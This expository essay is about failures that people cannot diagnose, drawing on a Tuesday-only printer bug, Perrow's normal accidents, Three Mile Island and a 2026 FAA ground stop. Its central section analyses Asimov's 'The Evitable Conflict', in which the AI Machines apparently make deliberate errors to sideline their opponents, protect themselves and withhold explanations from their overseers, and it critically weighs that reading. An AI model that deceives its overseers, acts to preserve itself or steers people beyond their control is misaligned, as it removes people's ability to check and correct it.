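# Machine failures that no human can diagnose

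## What it means to diagnose a machine's failure

Fault diagnosis means tracing a machine's failure to the defect that caused it. A mechanic does it when a car won't start, and a team of engineers does it when a power grid fails. A diagnosis is good enough when it explains the failure and predicts what will fix it. If the mechanic blames the battery, a new battery should start the car, and if it doesn't, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

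Some failures resist this treatment, even when the people looking for the defect built the machine and all their instruments read normal. People then say that no human can diagnose the failure. This claim matters most for systems that many people depend on at once, such as air traffic control, cloud computing, power grids, aircraft and, more recently, AI systems. The claim is also vague, and testing it requires a few definitions.

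### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to "failure", "error" and "fault", which are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a failure is the event at which that service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", such as a bad line of code or a damaged cable.

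Faults, errors and failures form a chain. A latent, or dormant, fault can sit in a system for years until some input or condition activates it and it produces an error. The error may then spread between components, and if it affects the service users receive, the system has failed. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never needs it, or because a backup compensates for it. Hatton's *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* cites a finding by Adams that a third of all software faults caused failures so rarely that in practice they never did. A fault found in a failed system is therefore not necessarily the one that caused the failure.

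A home printer provides a simple example. *I am unable to print from open office* (abrianb, 2008), a bug report for the Ubuntu operating system, described a Brother printer that printed from other programs but not from the office suite OpenOffice. Other owners of Brother printers joined the discussion. The problem was intermittent, and they suspected software updates, then OpenOffice, then the print system. One of them completely removed and reinstalled OpenOffice and reported that this had solved the problem, but it came back. About seven months after the first report, a user named Steve wrote that his wife had complained that OpenOffice would never print on Tuesdays, and had then shown him that this was true.

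The fault lay in a small utility called "file", which guesses a document's type by comparing its contents with a list of patterns. In *file incorrectly labeled as Erlang JAM file*, jgallo worked out that one pattern should have matched a rare kind of program file by looking for the text "Tue Jan 22 14:32:44 MET 1991" at a fixed position near the start. The pattern did not mark the spaces as part of the text, so the utility looked only for "Tue". OpenOffice wrote the date into each document it sent for printing, and when the printer's driver script copied the document, the name of the day landed at that position in the copy. This caused no problem on other days, but on Tuesdays "file" labelled the document as a program. The wrong label was the error, and the failure was that no page came out of the printer.

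Steve also tested his explanation by changing "Tue" to "XTue" in a saved print file, and the file printed. Testing a prediction is half of a diagnosis, and the reinstallation had not included such a test.

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "solid" if people can reproduce its activation and "elusive" if they cannot do so systematically. They hold that most faults left in large, complex software are elusive. The label depends partly on what the investigators know. The Tuesday fault seemed elusive for months and became solid once somebody knew which day to try.

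Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what a system is for, which may differ from its written specification. A system can meet its specification and still fail its users because the specification was wrong. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that somebody may have to judge whether one has happened.

### Four tasks that can come apart

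Diagnosing a machine's failure means locating the fault (localisation) and explaining how it caused the failure. Dealing with a failure also involves two other tasks, detecting it and restoring service.

Engineers already divide the work along roughly these lines. *A Survey on Automated Log Analysis for Reliability Engineering* (He, He and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on logs, the text records that programs write as they run, and treats spotting an anomaly and diagnosing a failure as separate problems. *A Recovery-Oriented Approach for Software Fault Diagnosis in Complex Critical Systems* (Carrozza and Natella, 2012) covers the phases of error detection, fault location and recovery. It does not include an explanation phase, and an automatic system that only has to choose the right recovery action does not need one.

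The printer shows how far the tasks can come apart:

- The print system failed at detection while its users succeeded. Nothing came out, yet the queue listed the jobs as "completed" and reported no errors.
- The users restored a sort of service without locating anything. They exported their letters to PDF and printed them from another program, which abrianb said "gets old".
- jgallo located the fault without explaining the failure. The original report gives the faulty pattern and a one-line test that triggers it, and no printer appears in it. Somebody else made the connection later.
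- Steve explained the failure without restoring service for anyone but himself and those willing to edit a script. On Launchpad, the site where Ubuntu users report bugs, he offered a workaround for his own printer's driver and wrote that he could not recommend a fix. Ubuntu's corrected version of "file" dates from June 2009, some three months of Tuesdays later.

The Ubuntu tester who checked the correction could reproduce the wrong label but not the printing failure, probably because he owned a different Brother model. He approved the correction anyway, based on the labeling error alone.

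Engineers normally restore service first and diagnose the failure later, if at all. Avižienis and colleagues note that design faults are usually corrected offline, after the service is back. A system that works again is therefore weak evidence that anyone understands why it stopped.

### The dispute over "root cause"

Accident reports often name a root cause, the one thing from which everything else followed. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook calls this "fundamentally wrong". He argues that hazardous systems such as hospitals and power stations acquire layers of defence over time, such as backup equipment, training, procedures and rules. These stop most single faults before they cause harm, so a catastrophe requires several small faults at once, each necessary but none sufficient. Because only the combination is sufficient, no single fault is *the* cause. Cook thinks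 people name one anyway out of a "social, cultural need to blame".

Avižienis and colleagues, who come from computer engineering, support the factual part of this. They write that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to stem from several coexisting faults. Their definition of a fault as an "adjudged" cause also allows for someone to judge what the cause was.

Which condition people call the cause of a failure depends partly on whom they expect to act. The Tuesday failure needed at least four conditions. OpenOffice had to write the date into the document, which other programs did not do. The driver script had to shift the date and then rely on "file" to identify the result. The pattern in "file" had to contain its mistake, and the day had to be Tuesday. The page would have printed if any one of these had been missing. OpenOffice's developers could have dropped the date, Brother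 could have rewritten its script, the maintainers of "file" could have corrected the pattern, and the user could have waited until Wednesday. The maintainers who handled Apache OpenOffice's *Issue 92946*, the office suite's own record of the problem, treated their program's date as a background condition and closed the issue as invalid because the bug was in "file".

Philosophers call this the problem of selection, the question of how, if at all, causes differ from background conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists it among the basic questions about causation. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer.

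Cook's conclusion does seem too strong for the printer. Unlike the other three conditions, the mistake in the pattern made "file" do something its makers never intended, and correcting it removed the wrong label for every printer whose driver relied on "file". Conditions can all be necessary even when some are much better targets for repair than others. But Cook is writing about systems with many defences, and a home printer has almost none. His practical warning holds up better for the systems he has in mind. Their mix of latent faults (he calls them latent "failures") changes all the time, so the same combination is unlikely to return, and a remedy aimed at the last event before the failure prevents little. Worse, the remedy usually adds parts and connections, which can contain new latent faults.

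He also warns that hindsight makes clues look more obvious than they were. In the printer thread, for example, the message in which abrianb announced that printing had stopped again carries the email stamp "Tue, Aug 12, 2008". The stamp is obvious to anyone who knows the answer, but several people read that thread while looking for a pattern and saw it as an ordinary date.

An investigator has diagnosed a failure once they know which conditions combined to cause it, and how, well enough to say which changes would have prevented it. They do not need to find a single root cause.

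### Complicated and complex systems

How hard a failure is to diagnose depends on the kind of system. A complicated system has many parts, but each can be studied separately. A clockmaker can take a wheel out of a clock, examine it and trust the result, because the wheel doesn't change when it goes back in. In a complex system, the parts change one another's behaviour. In road traffic, for example, each driver brakes and changes lane in response to the others. A jam can form even when every car works properly, so inspecting one car won't explain it.

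The printing chain was troublesome but only complicated. Steve could split it between two steps, compare how "file" identified the original document and the copy, and see where the label went wrong. Cook, by contrast, describes complex systems, in which safety belongs to the whole system rather than to any person, device or department within it. The people in such a system keep adjusting to the equipment and to one another, and new technology that removes a familiar kind of failure often makes a rarer and larger one possible. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of accidents starts from such effects, called this property interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and nobody sees.

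Most real systems are partly like a clock and partly complex, and size is a poor guide to which side dominates. The difference matters because testing the parts one at a time, as a clockmaker would, can fail completely in a complex system. Every part can pass while the whole system still fails. The fault may then not lie in any one part, and an explanation has to describe an interaction between parts.

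### Four strengths of the claim

"No human can diagnose it" can mean at least four things, and the cases that follow are grouped by meaning. The examples here are invented.

1. No single person can diagnose it. A hospital's computers keep double-booking an operating theatre, and a nurse, a network engineer and the supplier's programmer each hold a third of the explanation.
2. The available experts cannot diagnose it in the time that matters. A chemical reactor starts to overheat, its engineers would need two days to find out why, and the operators have eleven minutes.
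3. People cannot diagnose it without machine help. A payment network rejects one transaction in a million because of a clash among forty settings, which a search program finds overnight and no team could find by reading.
4. Nobody could diagnose it with any obtainable evidence. A space probe falls silent, two different faults would have produced exactly the same silence, and the only record that could tell them apart was on board.

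The fourth of these implies the other three, but they don't all fall in a simple order of strength. The second is only about time, since a control room's entire staff can fail to diagnose a failure in eleven minutes that one engineer could diagnose in a week. The first is the weakest because it can be true even if three people working together could diagnose the failure quickly.

The third claim needs care because almost all diagnosis of software uses some machine help. According to He and colleagues, logs are often the only record of what a program did while it ran, and they cite systems that produce 50 gigabytes of logs an hour, which is too much for anyone to read unaided. If searching a log counted as machine help, the third claim would be true of nearly every large computer system and not very informative. It becomes more interesting when the machine supplies the reasoning as well as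 the data, especially when people cannot check that reasoning themselves.

The fourth claim is the hardest to establish, and a long run of failed attempts does not prove it. The Tuesday fault went unexplained for months while several people worked on it, until one man explained it using his wife's observation and a text editor. Somebody who makes the fourth claim has to show that at least two explanations fit all the evidence that anyone could still collect, even if a recorder fitted before the failure might have settled the matter.

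## Asimov's Machines: an error that no one can check

Isaac Asimov's science-fiction collection *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", which first appeared in a magazine in June 1950. In the story, four computers called the Machines run the world economy. They have started to make small mistakes, and even the people responsible for them seem unable to diagnose the cause with any evidence they can get. An invented story can't show that such failures happen, but its characters lay out their evidence and reason from it step by step, so a reader can check whether their conclusion follows.

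### Small mistakes in a well-run economy

In the story, Earth in 2052 has four Regions, each with its own Machine. The Machines work out what every industry should produce, and people follow their directions because they think this is wisest. The Machines count as robots, so the Three Laws of Robotics apply to them. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must also obey orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two laws.

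Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, describes the trouble to Susan Calvin, a "robopsychologist" at the company that built the Machines. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months late. The mercury mines at Almaden, Spain, have underproduced since the spring, and a vat-grown food plant at Tientsin, China, has laid men off. Byerley admits none of this is serious, since the world could use up the extra steel within days. But he worries because the Machines are not supposed to make mistakes, and he thinks world peace depends on them.

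The story gives one measure of a Machine's performance. Ching Hso-lin, who administers the Eastern Region, tells Byerley that waste in the past year was less than a tenth of one percent of turnover. Byerley answers that it was nearer a thousandth of one percent in the Machine's first years. Waste as a share of turnover may therefore have risen as much as a hundredfold. Ching has no complaints. He expects imperfections to increase with complications, and the yeast industry that feeds his Region has grown twentyfold in a decade and now raises some two thousand strains, many with special diets. Growth alone would not explain the rise, because the figure is already a share of turnover, but added complexity might. Neither man knows how much waste a faultless Machine would leave in such an economy, so neither can tell whether the figure indicates a fault in the Machine.

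### Why nobody can check the Machines

Byerley first asked Vincent Silver, the manufacturer's Director of Research, to have his staff look for a fault. Silver said that no human could. A team of mathematicians had spent several years calculating an artificial brain that could do similar calculations itself. They used that brain to calculate a more complicated one, then repeated the process with each new brain, and produced the Machines after ten such steps.

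People did the first calculation themselves, so they could presumably check it. To check any later design, they would have to check the calculation a machine did for it, then that machine's own design, and so on back to the first. An earlier brain might be able to examine a later one, but somebody would then have to check the earlier brain. AI systems that help to build their successors raise a milder version of the same problem. Silver's claim is also limited in scope, since Byerley explains that the Machines are not all-round geniuses and have advanced beyond detailed human control only in their own job of collecting and analysing data.

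When engineers can't look inside a device, they can sometimes run several copies and look for the one that differs. Byerley has four Machines to compare, but all four are giving imperfect results. Calvin sees at once that a single faulty Machine would have this effect. Each one uses the results of the other three as correct data, so a false answer from one produces false answers in the others.

Dates might have helped show where a spreading error began. Byerley hears several rough ones: the canal was on schedule six months ago, the Almaden shortfall goes back to the spring, and Tientsin began closing vats in the last few months. He never tries to put them in order. The order might not have shown the origin, though, because an error could pass from Machine to Machine well before anyone at a mine or a steelworks noticed its effects.

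Calvin explains a robot's odd behaviour by working out how the Three Laws conflict, so she doesn't need to look inside it. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), an analysis of the stories for computer professionals, describes an example from another story. A robot with an unusually strong tendency to protect itself receives a weak order to approach something dangerous, and it circles the danger at the distance where the order and the tendency balance. The circling looks like madness to anyone who doesn't know the Laws. But the Machines are so specialised that the Laws have little room to conflict, and Calvin calls her one method "virtually useless" on them.

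Byerley had also given a Machine the original data for the steel decision, its own answer and a record of what then happened, and asked it to explain the discrepancy. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver thought the Machine might have lacked the data for a definite answer, though he considered this unlikely, or that the First Law might have stopped it from giving any answer to data that implied it could harm a human being. Neither explanation rules out a fault, since a broken Machine could have given the same reply.

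### Three explanations rejected and a fourth accepted

Byerley cannot examine the Machines, so he rules out explanations one by one. He takes Silver's word that their circuits are not faulty. Silver accepts that the economy has gone slightly wrong but denies that the Machines have. He says that they correct themselves and that an error in their circuits would violate the laws of nature.

Byerley next suspects somebody is giving the Machines false data, and he tours the four Regions to find out. Hiram Mackenzie, who administers the Northern Region, tells him this is practically impossible. People and devices screen the data first, and the Machine then rejects any item that conflicts with the rest of its data. If asked to plan Iowa's farming around an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would give no answer. False data could get through only as part of a large, self-consistent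 set whose errors were too subtle for the Machine to detect or outside its experience. Mackenzie thinks constructing such a set is beyond human ability, or nearly so.

The remaining explanation is that people disobey the Machines, which cannot enforce their directions. Madame Szegeczowska, who administers the European Region, doubts that the Northern company in charge of Almaden has been consulting the Machine. Byerley finds a motive in the Society for Humanity, a small association of industrialists and other powerful men who resent taking orders from a computer. Five directors of World Steel belong to it, and so does at least one of the men involved with Almaden. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, was a member, as was Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant in the Eastern Region failed after a more efficient one opened in the same city. Byerley concludes that the Society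 is damaging the economy on purpose to destroy public faith in the Machines, and he plans to outlaw it.

Calvin answers that disobedience would not have this effect, because every departure from the Machine's directions becomes data for its next answer, so the Machine can allow for it. As an invented example, suppose a manager always makes a tenth less than the Machine directs. If the economy needs 900 tons, the Machine can direct him to make 1,000.

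She then proposes that the Machines are working correctly and making the errors deliberately. They work for all of humanity, she argues, so for them the First Law must mean that no Machine may harm humanity or, through inaction, allow it to come to harm. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else, and destroying the Machines would be the most likely cause of it. The Machines therefore protect themselves by easing their enemies out of power, with as little harm to them as possible. Vrasayana has taken a lesser job at the rival plant. The Northern company is selling the Almaden mines to a group of Spaniards. Villafranca has left the canal, and the directors of World Steel are losing control of the industry, "or will".

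Calvin reads the Machine's reply to Byerley as a refusal to explain. She points out that the Machine did not claim that there was no explanation or that it could not find one. She thinks it withheld the explanation because people would be unhappy to learn that the Machines were steering their future.

### Weak points in Calvin's answer

Calvin needs the premise that the Machines cannot malfunction, which comes from Silver, who also told Byerley that no human could check them. Silver cannot have learned this by inspecting the Machines, but he could have learned it from theory, since a designer can sometimes prove that a design corrects its own errors without examining every circuit. The proof would have to cover all ten design steps, though, and machines calculated most of them. Without the premise, Calvin cannot rule out an ordinary malfunction, which would explain the surplus steel and the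 late canal.

Byerley also rules out false data without considering missing data, although two of his officials bring it up. Mackenzie tells him about the buyers who grade cotton by pulling out a tuft and feeling it. Nobody, including the buyers, knows exactly what they are testing, so nobody can give that information to the Machine. Lincoln Ngoma, who administers the Tropic Region, remembers a labour shortage in Mexico that arose because too few women lived nearby, and nobody had thought to supply data on that. Mackenzie suggests that the recent troubles might not occur if more people thought to ask the proper questions. When Byerley sums up the tour for Calvin, he reports only that nobody can feed the Machines false data, but a Machine with sound circuits and true data could still go wrong because it lacked information that no one had measured.

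The best evidence for Calvin's explanation is that the errors seem to hurt members of the Society, a pattern we would not expect from random malfunctions. But the sample is poor. Byerley checked a handful of cases that came to mind, and did not count the members who had come to no harm or the errors that had hurt other people. The Society consists largely of men who run factories and industries, so its members are often in charge of whatever goes wrong. At Almaden he has found only one member for certain. If one senior manager in ten belonged to the Society, a board of ten would include at least one member about two times in three. The five members among World Steel's directors are harder to explain by chance.

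Tientsin doesn't fit the pattern. It was one of Byerley's first four examples, but neither he nor Calvin connects it with the Society, and the people who lost their jobs there were a few thousand workers. Vrasayana's iodine plant replaces Tientsin on the list without comment.

Calvin's reading of the Machine's reply is also strained. In ordinary English, a matter that "admits of" no explanation cannot be explained, yet Calvin says the Machine did not claim this. She treats "admit" as if it meant "confess". Her theory is also hard to reconcile with her earlier remark to Byerley that such limited machines left little room for the Laws to interact. She now supposes that the same Machines have extended the First Law, identified their political opponents and judged how much each of them could bear to lose.

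The canal is the only case in which someone claims a Machine gave a wrong answer. According to Ngoma, part of the works caved in, and staff ran Villafranca's data and assumptions through the Machine again. The result differed from the one he had used, which had not allowed for the effect of heavy rain on the sides of the cut. Villafranca insisted the Machine had given him a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. His superiors offered him a lower post, and he quit. Ngoma assumes Villafranca was protecting himself, but Asimov never settles the matter.

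At least four explanations fit what Ngoma remembers:

- Villafranca made a mistake, or ignored the Machine and lied about it.
- The Machine had an intermittent fault, of the kind that Avižienis and colleagues call elusive.
- The Machine had acquired new data between the two runs, perhaps about the rain itself, and so gave a better answer to the same question.
- The Machine gave Villafranca a bad answer on purpose, as Calvin's theory suggests.

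A saved copy of the Machine's first answer would show whether Villafranca was telling the truth, but not which of the other three explanations was correct. Nobody in the story mentions having such a copy. If Calvin is right, the canal's managers punished Villafranca for following the Machine's instructions.

Calvin calls her answer a guess, "based on a lifetime's experience with robots". She says people can only go on guessing, because the Machines will not explain themselves. This protects her theory from one sort of test, since their silence now counts in its favour. She does predict that Byerley will run into trouble at every step if he tries to ban the Society, and that the directors of World Steel will lose control of the industry. The story ends before either prediction can be tested, and a ban on a group of powerful men might well run into trouble even if the Machines did nothing.

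Asimov probably wants readers to believe Calvin, who is the expert and has the last word. Her theory explains more of the cases than Byerley's. But the evidence in the story shows neither that the Machines are acting deliberately nor that they are broken.

### Fault or purpose

Clarke also thinks the errors are intentional, but he thinks they are meant to reassure people in general, whereas Calvin thinks they remove people who threaten the Machines. He calls them "artificial stupidity", a way of encouraging people to think that robots are fallible and that humans still have a role. Both theories predict small and otherwise puzzling mistakes, as does the theory that something inside the Machines has broken, so the error of 20,000 tons of steel can't show which is right.

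Any behaviour, however strange, is exactly right for some purpose, even if that purpose is only to behave in that way. A record of what a machine did is therefore not enough to show that the machine is faulty. Without also knowing the machine's purpose, an investigator has no correct service to compare the record with.

The printer's failure to print on Tuesdays was easy to recognise as a mistake, since nobody could have thought that the author of the faulty pattern wanted to stop people printing letters once a week. People also gave the Machines their purpose, the First Law, but they cannot inspect the Machines to see what purpose emerged from ten rounds of calculation. Their only evidence is the behaviour they are trying to explain.

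Replacing a faulty part should remove any error it causes, but if an error serves a purpose, correcting it may only lead to another error elsewhere, as Calvin expects to happen with Byerley's ban. An investigator could look for this by correcting the errors one at a time and watching whether new ones harmed the same people. Byerley could have tried this at Almaden, where he had experts ready to send. He would have needed many trials, because the Machines recalculate everything whenever circumstances change, and a faulty Machine could also produce errors in new places.

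Even proof that the Machines acted on purpose would not settle whether they had failed. Byerley calls the idea that they are steering humanity "horrible", and Calvin replies that it may be wonderful. A March 2026 retelling in Deseret News notes that the story leaves readers to decide. By Calvin's standard, the Machines are doing their job, but Byerley could accept all her facts and still say that a system meant to serve people had escaped their control.

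### Forster, Lem and Wiener

E. M. Forster had already imagined a machine beyond human repair in "The Machine Stops" (1909). Its characters live underground in separate rooms and depend on a single worldwide Machine for air, food and company. The people who maintain it know their own tasks, but nobody understands the whole. When the Machine begins to decay, the apparatus that mends it also needs mending. Forster's characters can't fix the Machine, but it is plainly breaking down, so they don't face Byerley's question of whether anything is wrong.

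The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem praised the central theme of "The Evitable Conflict" in *Fantastyka i futurologia*, his long study of science fiction. He considered it valuable both for thinking about the future and on empirical grounds.

Ten years after the story appeared, the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised a worry close to Byerley's, but about real machines, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). One of his examples was a program that played checkers. It reviewed records of earlier games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener argued that such techniques keep designers and operators from effectively understanding many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions, and hide the "real tactical intentions" of many of its operations.

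Wiener was less pessimistic than Silver, and allowed that people might, in principle, sooner or later understand the behaviour of any machine they could build. But he worried that this could take years or generations while the machine acted at once, so that criticism would come too late. He therefore advised people to make sure beforehand that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Unlike Byerley, the owner does find out what went wrong.

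## Failures that arise between parts

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some of the worst industrial accidents have no single culprit of the kind Byerley looked for behind the Machines' errors. Several small faults combine in a way nobody planned for, and the operators cannot work out what is happening until the damage is done. Perrow thought such accidents were bound to happen eventually in certain kinds of system, however good the equipment and staff.

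### Perrow's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Something is always going wrong in a large system. The trouble can start in the equipment, but also in the design, the procedures, the operators, the supplies or the surroundings.
2. If the system is interactively complex, small faults can combine in ways that its designers never foresaw, and the operators either cannot see this happening or cannot make sense of what they see.
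3. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can work it out. They cannot pause the process while they think, and they have few substitutes for whatever has stopped working.
4. A system with both properties will therefore sooner or later have an accident that nobody could reasonably expect its operators to prevent.

Perrow called this a normal accident because it follows from the structure of the system. It may still be very rare.

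The theory requires a system to be both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's example of a complex but loosely coupled system is a university, where departments, budgets and timetables affect one another in surprising ways, but people usually have weeks to sort out the problems. A dam is tightly coupled, since nobody can pause the water, but its parts interact in simple and familiar ways, so an engineer who sees a leak knows what damage it could cause. A nuclear power station has both properties, which makes it Perrow's central case.

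Perrow, like Cook, thought that safety devices added as a remedy can cause new trouble. In 1966, a piece of metal came loose inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, melting some of the fuel. The metal belonged to a safety feature that the designers had added late in the project.

Perrow thought better management could not solve the problem in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Operators of a complex system need the freedom to investigate, because no rulebook covers every combination of faults, but tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions immediately, because there is no time to investigate. He thought no organisation could do both, and concluded that society should give up nuclear power altogether.

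### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example is the accident of 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to one reactor's steam generators, which carry away the reactor's heat, stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left valves on the backup pipes closed after maintenance, so no water got through. As heat built up, the pressure in the reactor's own cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The reactor then shut down automatically, as designed. The relief valve should have closed about ten seconds after it opened, but it stuck open, and the core's cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

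A lamp on the control panel went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, but nothing on the panel showed the valve's actual position. The operators saw that the lamp was off and believed the valve had shut. The lamp's wiring was a latent fault, harmless as long as the valve responded correctly to its signals.

The panel also didn't directly show how much water covered the core. The operators relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, because a high level there normally means that the whole system is full. But the relief valve sat on top of this tank. With the valve open, steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace the loss, but the operators, who had been trained not to overfill the system, reduced the flow.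 About half the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped from the plant.

Cutting the flow would have been sensible if the valve had been shut and the system full. One reading, the high temperature of the pipe leading away from the relief valve, suggested that the valve was open. But the valve had leaked slightly for some time before the accident, so the operators were used to a hot pipe, and they were also dealing with more than a hundred alarms.

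A supervisor who arrived for the next shift suspected the relief valve, and the staff then closed a second valve on the same pipe, about two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began. The supervisor had the same instruments as his colleagues, so "incomprehensible" is a little too strong a word for the failure. The operators could have understood it from the control room, but they did not do so in time.

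A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the operators' actions were the main reason a minor incident became a serious accident, though it also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. Perrow thought this was unfair to the operators, whose mistakes became obvious only once people knew about the valve.

Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so it wasn't damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wrote memos warning that the same mistake could uncover the core of another reactor, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

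Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, used this history in a 2001 article to argue that Three Mile Island was an ordinary failure of management to pass on a warning, not a normal accident. A defender of Perrow can answer that large organisations receive many warnings, that most come to nothing, and that the important ones are easy to pick out afterwards. This is true, but it changes the theory. On this account, the accident was hard to prevent because of how organisations handle information, whereas Perrow's second premise was about interactions nobody had foreseen.

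### Organisations that seem to avoid accidents

From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, a political scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues studied organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. Their examples included US Navy aircraft carriers, a Californian power company and US air traffic control. They found that people followed the formal hierarchy in quiet periods, but when the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, sometimes a very junior person.

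The organisational psychologist Karl Weick explained how this could avoid Perrow's contradiction. If training and shared stories give everyone the same assumptions, people on the spot can decide for themselves and still act as headquarters would want. Weick and his colleagues repeat the story of a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the crew sent every airborne aircraft to bases on land until they found it. The next day, the sailor's superiors commended him at a formal ceremony. An organisation that rewards people for reporting problems, even when the report stops work, will hear about small faults before they combine.

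A good record is weak evidence here, though, because Perrow never claimed that normal accidents were frequent. A system that has one catastrophe every fifty years on average has about a two-in-three chance of going twenty years without one. The researchers had also chosen organisations already known for their good records.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools on a case that should have favoured La Porte and Weick. The US military had handled nuclear weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan found a series of near misses in its records. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm that was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and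 sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. He also found that the military often learned little from these events, because the people involved had reasons to play them down. La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents. If so, the schools disagree mainly about how much good organisation can lower the odds of an accident, and Sagan's records don't settle this. The safeguards failed repeatedly, but no failure led to a nuclear explosion, and it is hard to tell from the records how much of that was luck.

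### Vague variables and missing controls

Hopkins had made a more general criticism in 1999, that Perrow never explained how to measure interactive complexity or tight coupling and placed industries on his chart by his own judgement. If people call a system complex only after it has surprised them, no accident can count against the theory. Hopkins added that the theory covers few accidents even by Perrow's own account. Perrow blamed the gas leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the explosion at Chernobyl on more ordinary failings, and did not count them as normal accidents.

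The criticism that these terms are vague is fair, but engineers can define them more precisely for particular systems. For example, an engineer could define coupling in advance as the time between the first sign of trouble and irreversible damage, and compare a reactor with a university on that scale. Complexity is harder to measure, because that would mean counting the interactions that nobody has thought of.

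Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both schools start from the wrong idea of safety because they focus on whether parts and people perform reliably. An accident can happen even when every part does what its specification requires. One of her examples is NASA's *Mars Polar Lander*, lost in 1999, whose sensors and software both met their specifications. Investigators thought the jolt of the legs unfolding had probably produced a signal that the software interpreted as a landing, causing it to switch off the engines about forty metres above the ground.

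Leveson sees such accidents as failures of control. She argues that designers should write down what must never happen, such as the engines stopping in mid-air, and then give some person or device the authority and information to prevent it. The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority to stop the leak but lacked the information, because the lamp showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. A sensor on the valve would have shown that it was open, whatever had made it stick. This is Leveson's best answer to Perrow, because such a safeguard can work even if nobody foresaw the particular combination of faults.

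Perrow could reply that the sensor might also fail, and that somebody first has to realise it is needed. A list of things that must never happen can include only what its writers thought of. This is a reason to expect some accidents, but it doesn't show that any particular one was unavoidable.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide. It was the third nationwide ground stop in 25 years and the longest since the 11 September 2001 attacks, according to the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

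The trouble began in a telecommunications network that a contractor, L3Harris Technologies, runs for the FAA. The network depends on routers, which direct data from one part of it to another and, according to KSL, help carry radio signals between controllers and the antennas that reach aircraft. L3Harris was replacing the network's copper lines with optical fibre, and its Cisco routers, made in 2001, with new ones from Juniper Networks, a subsidiary of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The FAA said the old routers should have been replaced in 2006, according to the Cyprus Mail.

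A radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, was one of the sites due for an upgrade. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the telecom provider was retiring the old copper wire there and had forced the FAA to switch to fibre (KUAF, *El Dorado router upgrade blamed for nationwide ground stop*, 2026).

Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports what FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December about what followed. An L3Harris technician tried to install the new router on 21 October and failed, then had trouble again when he came back on 13 November. He did not know that a defect in the main fibre line was making the connection unstable and preventing the router from configuring itself properly. He "forced" the installation through, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line, and a "firestorm" of signals flooded the network.

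The FAA put the flood at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*. Modern network equipment can usually handle this rate of 200 to 250 a second easily, but the FAA's older equipment became unstable. From about 3.30 p.m. Eastern Time, radio and radar feeds became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Controllers reported intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines, the Associated Press found.

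The order to stop departures went out at 3.54 p.m., according to The Signal's *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 5 hours* (2026), and the FAA lifted it at about 8.15. The stop therefore lasted about four hours and twenty minutes. The widely reported figure of nearly five hours fits better if counted from the first trouble at 3.30. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air and landed safely, helped by some radio frequencies and radar feeds that kept working throughout.

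Counts of the cancellations differ for a similar reason. The FAA counted about 12,462 on 13 November but cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them. Many outlets reported more than 18,000, a total that covers three days (Travel Noire, 2026). The disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers.

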